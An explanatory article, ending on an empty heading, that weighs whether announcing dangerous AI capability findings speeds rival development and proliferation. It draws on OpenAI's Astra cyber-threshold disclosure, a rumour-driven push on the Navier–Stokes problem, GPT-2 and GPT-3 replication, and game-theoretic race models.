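# Whether publicizing dangerous AI capability findings accelerates races and proliferation

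## What is announced, and how it could speed up rivals

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced systems look for such evidence, as do government testers and independent evaluators. Within any disclosure laws that apply, whoever finds it can make it public, report it confidentially to a government body or selected defenders, or stay silent. Public disclosure is the contested choice because it informs the developer's competitors, hostile governments and criminals as well as the people who would have to defend against the new capability.

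### How a finding comes about

Most findings start with an evaluation. Testers give the system tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. An ability may not show at the first attempt, so testers also try to elicit it with better instructions, extra software tools or additional training. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Developers then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or stop.

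OpenAI went through these steps in public in the summer of 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only the goal. In early August, an unreleased model, Astra, did well enough in internal tests that the company could no longer rule this level out. It reached that conclusion one night and announced it the next day, 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The statement listed precautions, including a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It gave no scores and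 did not describe how the testers had worked. On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Two days later the company released it with added protections against harmful use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### What a developer can disclose

The least a developer can disclose is that a system has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold, as OpenAI did on 7 August. A rival who reads this learns that the capability probably exists and who has it, but not by how much the system exceeds the threshold.

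A competitor with its own results on similar tasks can use published scores to estimate how far behind it is and to see what the leading model still can't do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a test of finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level.

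A developer could also explain how it produced the ability, or how testers elicited it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses the term "capability keys" for information that unlocks unexpected abilities in a model without much more computing power, such as a powerful set of training examples or an arrangement of prompts. Someone with such a key may be able to use an existing model instead of building a better one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but makes an exception for methods of eliciting more dangerous capabilities, which could be sensitive to share.

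Last, a developer can release the model itself. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw users' access. If it publishes the trained parameters, or weights, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept Astra on its own servers and limited its cyber capabilities, and that the company conceded this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

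The dispute over announcements is about publishing thresholds and scores. Publishing a working recipe or a set of weights gives others much of the capability directly, and the argument about that is older and separate. In practice the two kinds of disclosure are hard to keep apart, because a bare statement that a model is dangerous is hard to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options for what outside evaluators who work inside a developer could publish, from nothing, to confirmation that a review took place, to a detailed report. Confirming only the review avoids most of the security and legal risk but doesn't tell readers what the evaluators found. Describing the access they had and the limits they met helps readers decide how far to trust the result. Developers who want officials to believe a warning therefore have a reason to add detail that rivals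 can also read.

### True information that does harm

The general term for this worry is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false alarms.

Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard bear on AI announcements. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in AI, elicitation recipes and model weights. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to replicate it and succeed. In an AI announcement, this is the feasibility signal, the news that something can be done. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. An adversary has to search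 among countless ways to do harm, and a warning that singles out an especially potent one shortens the search.

A signaling hazard arises when sharing information reveals a hidden quality of the sender. Bostrom's examples are academics who avoid disreputable topics to protect their reputations, but the idea also applies to AI companies. A company that warns of its model's hacking ability also reveals, intentionally or not, that it has built a very strong model. Bostrom separately classed hazards by who gains from the information. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who may attack, and a competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor who may intend no harm. A single announcement can create both.

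None of this is a case for secrecy, and Bostrom did not present it as one. He catalogued the harms and left it to others to judge how often they occur and how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He added that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

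### The warning of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, applied this kind of reasoning to AI testing. They mainly argued for doing more evaluations and reporting more of the results to other developers, regulators, scientists and the public. Near the end of their paper, they listed ways this could go wrong, two of which have shaped the debate since.

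One risk was that testing and reporting could spread dangerous capabilities or hasten their development. Shevlane and colleagues listed results, test datasets, elicitation techniques and deliberately dangerous trained models as potentially hazardous information. They thought results alone could spur investment in new weapons programmes, offensive hacking or digital repression. The other risk was competitive pressure. A developer that saw a competitor's results before release could guess what product was coming and rush out its own, spending less time on safety. And since dangerous abilities often accompany general ability, a company that read a report about a hazard could discover that it was falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

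Despite their warning, Shevlane and colleagues suggested one possible policy under which companies would still report findings to each other. A company would promptly report alignment problems, meaning cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, with only a high-level account of the model's training. For dangerous capabilities, it would report only that a model had passed a threshold, set high so that the report revealed little, and would withhold the rest until release. OpenAI's sparse statement of 7 August 2026 resembles this, but was public. The warning rested on reasoning about incentives. Shevlane and colleagues described what competitors could do and cited earlier work on technology races, but gave no case of a developer that had sped up after reading someone else's safety results.

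### The fear, and a change of mind

People who oppose public announcements, or want them delayed, can point to three effects. A rival that was unsure whether an ability was within reach learns from the feasibility signal that the effort is worthwhile. It may also learn that it is behind and respond with pursuit, a decision to speed up its own research because of what it has learned about another developer. Thieves, including the intelligence services of hostile states, learn which company's computers are worth breaking into. All three effects can occur even if the announcement is entirely true and the developer's motives are good.

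Supporters of openness argue that people outside the company could make good use of the same news. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts catch mistakes in a company's tests, and that biosecurity specialists and officials need to hear immediately when a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. In the same piece, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for disclosure closer to the moment of discovery, so that the public has more time to prepare. Defenders gain the most from that time, which runs from the warning until attackers have the same capability.

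In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treated openness as having several dimensions that a developer can adjust separately. Openness about safety techniques seemed clearly good to him. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it would help governments see when to step in and help societies prepare, but could make the race worse.

Daniel Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness in AGI development. He co-wrote the 2023 warning while working at OpenAI and later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He explained his new view in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He had once thought openness about its development was bad for humanity because it would cause an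 intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using the technology to seize power. In particular, he had expected announcements of milestones to make rivals race harder.

He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also worries more than he did about secrecy at home, which would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the most powerful systems were safe and a similarly small group to control them. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, but he would not publish everything, and he wants the weights kept from terrorists.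 He accepts that some bad actors will learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in his new view.

Two claims support that change of mind, and a reader could accept either without the other. The claim about secrecy at home concerns the benefits of openness, and would hold even if announcements sped rivals up somewhat. The factual claim about rivals is that an announcement can't accelerate them if they are already at full speed. That seems too hasty, because a laboratory working at full speed can still move people and computing power from one goal to another, and news of a competitor's success is a plausible reason to do so.

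### Faster than what?

An announcement speeds up a rival if the rival matches the new capability sooner than it would have without the announcement. Suppose a rival would have taken twelve months if it had heard nothing, but takes ten after an announcement. The announcement sped it up by two months, though an observer who sees only the announcement and the rival's arrival ten months later could wrongly attribute the whole catch-up to it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this comparison mathematically, with a competitor who observes a warning and either keeps to its planned research schedule or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Real schedules are mostly secret, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether OpenAI changed its release plans because of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with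 unusual skill at finding software flaws.

A capability that a company doesn't announce usually becomes public anyway, because companies build models to sell them, and a release reveals much of what a warning would have. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. Early disclosure can make the news public sooner by about that much, or by less if employees talk or spies succeed first. OpenAI made its first statement about Astra only 27 days before the release, so if it had kept quiet and launched on the same date, its rivals would have lost at most 27 days' notice. The case for silence is stronger when a developer plans to hold a model back for a long time or never release it.

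The comparison also depends on which harm it measures, because a faster race and wider proliferation are different harms. A race is competition in which developers or states gain by being first and are tempted to cut safety for speed. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, whether they develop it independently, copy it, steal it or download it. If an announcement leads two front-runners to shorten their safety testing but both keep their models secure, the race becomes more dangerous, though the capability may reach only those who were already about to have it. A leaked elicitation technique that works on an old model could instead give thousands of people a dangerous capability without speeding up any leading laboratory. Kembery points out that people can augment old models, so a model well below the frontier stays potentially dangerous for as long as copies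 exist.

Dangerous capabilities also spread without announcements, which can at most speed up the process. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in internal evaluations in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to ten months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. It cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce more recent jumps, including that of Mythos Preview. If they do so on a similar schedule, many more people will have such capabilities within a year regardless of what the leading developers announce, and the harm from an announcement would be limited to the spread it causes before then.

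## How an announcement shows rivals that something can be done

Showing that a capability is achievable can speed up a rival only if the rival was unsure of this beforehand and is able to act on the news.

### A rival's calculation

A laboratory deciding whether to start a project weighs the cost against the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose that matching a competitor's new capability would cost 10 and be worth 100. If the managers put their chance of success at 5%, the expected return is 5, which is an expected loss of 5. At 40%, the expected return is 40, which is an expected gain of 30. The project breaks even at 10%, the cost divided by the value, so news of a competitor's success leads the managers to start only if it raises their estimate from below 10% to above it. A rival that already put its chance at 30% would have expected to gain 20 and gone ahead without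 the news.

A jump from 5% to 40% is plausible. A team's chance of success is the chance that the thing can be done at all, multiplied by the chance that the team manages it if it can be done. If managers put the first at one in eight and the second at 40%, they get 5%. Once a competitor succeeds, they know it can be done, and their estimate rises to 40%. The news can't raise it further, because it doesn't improve the team's skill or equipment. A weak team with a 4% chance of achieving something known to be possible would still expect to lose 6.

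News can also narrow the search. A laboratory with ten candidate approaches may have to pay for all ten, but if it learns which kind worked for someone else, it can spend its money on that kind. How far the search narrows depends on how much detail the news contains. A bare statement that a model has crossed a capability threshold shows that this is possible but barely narrows the search, whereas a description of how testers elicited the ability could eliminate most of it.

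The illustration has so far fixed the prize at 100, but a competitor's success may shrink it. If coming second were worth only 20, a 40% chance of success would return 8 on average, and the project would still lose money. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a research race between firms that don't know how hard their project is. When one firm completes an intermediate step, its rival has fallen behind and is less likely to win. But the rival also learns that the project may be easier than it feared ("If you can do that, why not me?"), and which effect is larger depends on the case. Choi suggested that the model might also explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. In AI, second place is often worth having, since customers buy from several developers and a state may want a capability because another state has it. The encouraging effect is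 therefore probably stronger than in a race for a single patent.

### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The best-documented recent case began with a rumour about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and six were still open at the end of August 2026. One of the six concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

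On Tuesday 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they then set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. They ran many copies of it as agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

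The researchers also included some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of these, on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of some 10,000 agents proved that the fluid motion described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

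Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that a rumour had set this off. He wrote that people online were saying Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem, and that "we were curious if ours could do it too", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Within a day, a rumour with no published proof or paper behind it had prompted a leading laboratory to redirect staff and a good deal of its computing power.

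The rumour was also partly wrong. It traced back to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. With help from several companies' models, they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an external force applied, and had a computer-checked proof by 22 August, but they had not solved a Millennium problem. A developer that overstates a dangerous capability finding could therefore spur its competitors as much as one that reports it accurately, for as long as they believe the claim.

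It is harder to judge how much time the rumour saved. OpenAI says the rumour started its search, but it also cites the model's "step change in performance" as a motive, and it had been training the model since 28 August, four days before the rumour. A company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited days or months. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved the Euler question, and that result also suggested that Navier–Stokes might be solvable.

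Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had learned more than the bare news. He and Alpöge used an approach called forcing, which relies on a carefully chosen external force, and he says he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. According to Live Science, he wrote that he heard on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he said OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method to the pair's. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so OpenAI's agents could have reached the method without a leak. OpenAI says it looked at no specific user data but cannot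 rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, knowing the method narrowed OpenAI's search, and the episode is weaker evidence of what a bare rumour can do.

Buckmaster and Alpöge, in turn, had wanted more time to write up their results, but published early once they knew OpenAI was working on the subject. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he called "AI slop".

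Mathematics isn't a hazard, and it suits this kind of chase unusually well because the target is precisely defined and a computer can check the answer. OpenAI also already had the model and the chips. In the illustration, an attempt that costs 1 instead of 10 is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%, so even a doubtful rumour could persuade a laboratory to try. But the lower cost also makes it more likely that the laboratory would have tried without any rumour.

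Attacks on software also take little effort to attempt and are quick to check. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about OpenAI's paper of the same name, drew this comparison and asked whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now trigger millions of dollars of spending. He had in mind a case from his post eleven days earlier, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), which passed on a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Developers had shared a security fix publicly for discussion, which used to leave them days to prepare a release. About ten minutes later, a website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. Because a published fix points to the faulty code, the case is closer to an announcement that includes technical detail than to a statement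 that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Two earlier OpenAI models have a longer record because other groups tried to copy or surpass them and some described how they did it. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

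By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some kept their copies private, but two master's students at Brown University published a full-size model before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and built a new training set from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They valued the computing at about $50,000.

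The students were partly reacting to OpenAI's caution. They wrote that withholding the model depended on its being hard to copy, and they wanted to show that it wasn't. OpenAI's announcement gave them a motive, but much of the means came from OpenAI's paper and Grover's code. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that, once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version, motivated people could replicate the results whether or not it released the rest. According to MIT Technology Review, Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

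The publicity had much less effect on people without technical skill. OpenAI monitored online forums where disinformation and hate campaigns tend to form, and found users discussing ways to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this to media coverage of the announcement. The users showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. States and skilled criminal groups are the hardest to observe.

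GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was much harder to copy. According to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, Google's sister company DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. The study estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and that it took a core team of 11 people instead of 25.

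Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor in the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. An accelerating factor is something that made development easier or more likely without being strictly necessary. The effect was clearest at DeepMind and Google, which already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities thinks they had not done so because they had not grasped how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with size.

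The study also estimates that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to build a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves with a model's size, data and computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from one to 18 months, so the effect could have been trivial or very large. The estimate is one researcher's judgement from a handful of cases, and it doesn't isolate the effect of publicity because the papers contained methods as well as news. Public interest in GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks after the paper came out, and rose steeply only when early users posted demonstrations of what the model could do.

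Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, repeat the conclusion that GPT-3's release sped up the spread of similar models, but they rely on Cottier's study and add no new evidence. They also think that when the effects of publishing are uncertain, the fact that it can't be undone should count in favour of waiting. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months later. It thinks both delays probably slowed others down significantly, though it did not measure by how much. But silence also does irreversible harm, because defenders lose time they would have used to prepare.

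### Rivals that the news does not move

In 2020, DeepMind and Google could have built a model like GPT-3 but had not made it a priority. Few rivals are in that position. Some are already convinced that a capability is achievable, like the Soviet Union, whose spies had reported on the American atomic bomb before its first test. Leading AI developers in 2026 hardly need persuading that larger models will be more capable, or that models good at writing code can also find flaws in it. News of a competitor's hacking results could still change their priorities, but a rival building a better model for commercial reasons may acquire the same skill without trying to.

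Other rivals are convinced by an announcement but can't act on it. After May 2020 anyone could read that GPT-3 existed and roughly how it worked. Even so, Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that for the next two years the only publicly known models of that kind came from companies that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million, some of them working with universities or states. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Rethink Priorities did its study. The main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train such models. Data and ideas were not serious bottlenecks, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public.

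The cost barrier falls over time even without announcements. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this as the result of two improvements. A dollar buys more computing operations, and better training methods get more performance from those operations. The paper cites estimates that operations per dollar on machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Training a system to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

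If both trends held for a dangerous capability, the computing cost of reaching it would fall by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The rival in the earlier illustration believed it had a 5% chance of success and faced a cost of 10. If computing made up the whole cost, it would fall to 5 after about six and a half months. The project would then break even, and the rival could start without an announcement. An announcement on the first day would let it start six and a half months earlier. This calculation assumes that the trends apply to dangerous capabilities, and progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to hacking or biology. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their training methods, which then reach others through leaks, departing employees or independent rediscovery. Costs would fall more slowly for a rival that has to wait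 to get the methods in these ways.

Pilz and colleagues call this widening of access the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, letting a developer with a fixed budget train a better model every year. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and to have more advanced models by the time smaller developers reach the same capabilities. This lead gives them and governments time to prepare defences, but it does not stop the capability from spreading.

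The pattern has exceptions, because some hazards may not need much computing. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Price would stop few people from building such a tool. The main obstacle would be not knowing what to build or how, so an announcement that one had worked could matter more than it did for GPT-3.

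## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

Rivals learn from an announcement how far along a developer is, as well as what is possible. Even a rival already working at full speed can respond by cutting its safety testing. Researchers have modelled this temptation since 2013. In their models, openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how close the rivals are and how much the outcome depends on luck.

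### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.5 that chooses safety 0.8 scores 0.7, and loses to a team with capability 1.2 that chooses safety 0.3 and scores 0.9. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

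Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is high, the capability gaps between teams are usually too large for a laggard to close by skimping on safety.

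Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, for three states of knowledge. With no information, teams don't know any capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

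| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

For two bitter rivals, each increase in what they know makes the race more dangerous. Cutting corners hurts a team only if it wins, because the loser never switches its system on. A team that knows it is weak seldom wins, so it risks little by being careless, and carelessness may be its only chance. With private information, disaster is therefore likely only if both teams are weak, since a weak team can't beat a strong one. With public information, a strong team also cuts corners when it sees a competitor close behind. Two strong teams can easily be close together, so this danger persists even when capability matters more. Doubling µ, the importance of capability,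 from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level under private information, but only to a little over half under public information.

The third row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this in the body of the paper but not in its abstract.

The no-information column also has little bearing on announcements. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer with a dangerous capability finding has tested its own model, and its main competitors have tested theirs. It can choose only between something like private information and something like public information, and secrecy isn't always the safer of those two in Armstrong and colleagues' race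 model.

### When luck can decide the winner

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up for a race between two states, but drops the assumption that the higher score always wins. A state's chance of winning is instead 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. A lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the model becomes the one used by Armstrong and colleagues.

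A race is less decisive when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and more decisive when the technology is a refinement of something that already exists. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more.

In this model, the effect of revealing capabilities depends on how far apart the states are. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because neither expects the laggard to catch up, but states that discover they are close cut back drastically on safety.

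Both effects are easiest to calculate when there is no luck. The leader's safety under public information is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams have enmity 0.8, and the leader has capability 1.2 and the laggard 0.3. The gap of 0.9 exceeds the enmity, so the leader can choose complete safety, which gives it a score of 0.2. To beat that, the laggard would have to cut its safety below 0.1, and its system would work less than 10% of the time. If it lets the leader win, it gets a payoff of 0.2 for certain, so it doesn't try to win and there is no risk of disaster.

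Now suppose the laggard has capability 1.12, so that the gap is only 0.08. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just below 0.92, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.92, compared with 0.2 from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.1, the level at which the laggard no longer gains by undercutting it. The laggard would then need a safety level below 0.02 to win, so its expected payoff from winning would be less than the 0.02 it gets from losing. With the leader's safety at 0.1, the risk of disaster is 90%.

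If each team knew only its own capability, the leader couldn't tell these situations apart, so its safety level under the private-information formula would be 0.67 in both, with a 33% risk of disaster. Revealing the teams' positions lowers the risk from 33% to zero when they are far apart and raises it from 33% to 90% when they are close.

Luck especially weakens the second effect. For two teams with enmity 0.8 that know they are equally capable, the model's payoffs imply a 75% risk of disaster when decisiveness (m) is 10, 50% when it is 5 and none when it is 2.5. Under private information, teams raise their safety more slowly as decisiveness falls, because the winner is usually well ahead and a little more luck hardly changes its chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, averaging over all the capabilities the two states might have. Public information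 was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. At a decisiveness of 6, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on, because nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confidently researchers predict progress, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and the race became more dangerous. By the same test, the decisiveness of AI development has probably risen, since companies now base spending on scaling laws.

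In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They took this as a sign that AI development was uncertain enough for openness to help. In the journal article, they noted that experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress has since been much faster than those experts expected, which gives more weight to the article's other advice, that private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race. They also cautioned against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

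In a further extension, the loser can also cause disasters, for example by testing an immature system. This fits AI better than assuming that only the winner's system can do harm, since a company in second place also releases its models. This change raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, because each state bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness and so takes less care.

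### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War and after. In the space race, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a narrow lead by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which had not been hurrying its own satellite programme, made it a priority and launched a satellite four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without revealing them, and no rival raced to respond. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, wide gaps between states are public knowledge, and most states that could build a weapon don't try.

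The fourth case is the race for intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of the real Soviet position might have prevented this race.

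Their own figures cast some doubt on that. The United States discovered its lead in 1961, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so knowing that it was ahead did not stop it from building more. The researchers also chose the four cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it. South Africa's rivals, for instance, may have had reasons other than ignorance for not racing.

Whether a wide gap calms a race depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, report that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, so a bitter enemy that learns it is far behind may take more risks.

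### Progress and methods

A developer can keep its progress secret, its methods secret, or both. The Manhattan Project hid its existence and its techniques. An AI company can instead announce that its model has crossed a capability threshold but keep its training methods secret, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The race models concern only secrecy about progress. In them, learning a rival's capability changes how careful a team is, but not how capable it is. If a laggard learned the leader's methods, its capability would rise and the gap would shrink. In the example of the distant teams, the leader had capability 1.2, the laggard 0.3, and the risk of disaster was zero. If leaked methods raised the laggard's capability to 0.9, the gap would fall to 0.3, the leader would cut its safety to 0.375, and the risk would be 62.5%. So one could accept the argument for being open about progress in uncertain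 races and still want developers to guard their methods closely.

Real announcements blur this distinction, because news that helps a rival choose what to work on makes it, in the model's terms, slightly more capable. Public information in these models also means that both teams know both capabilities, whereas a developer that publishes a finding reveals its own position and may learn nothing about its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the models decides whether to disclose. They suggested voluntary disclosure as a subject for later work, and Ding's model of safety warnings addresses it. The older models also leave out defenders, so they include the harm that openness does through the race but not the protection that a warning might bring.

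### Restraint that rivals can see

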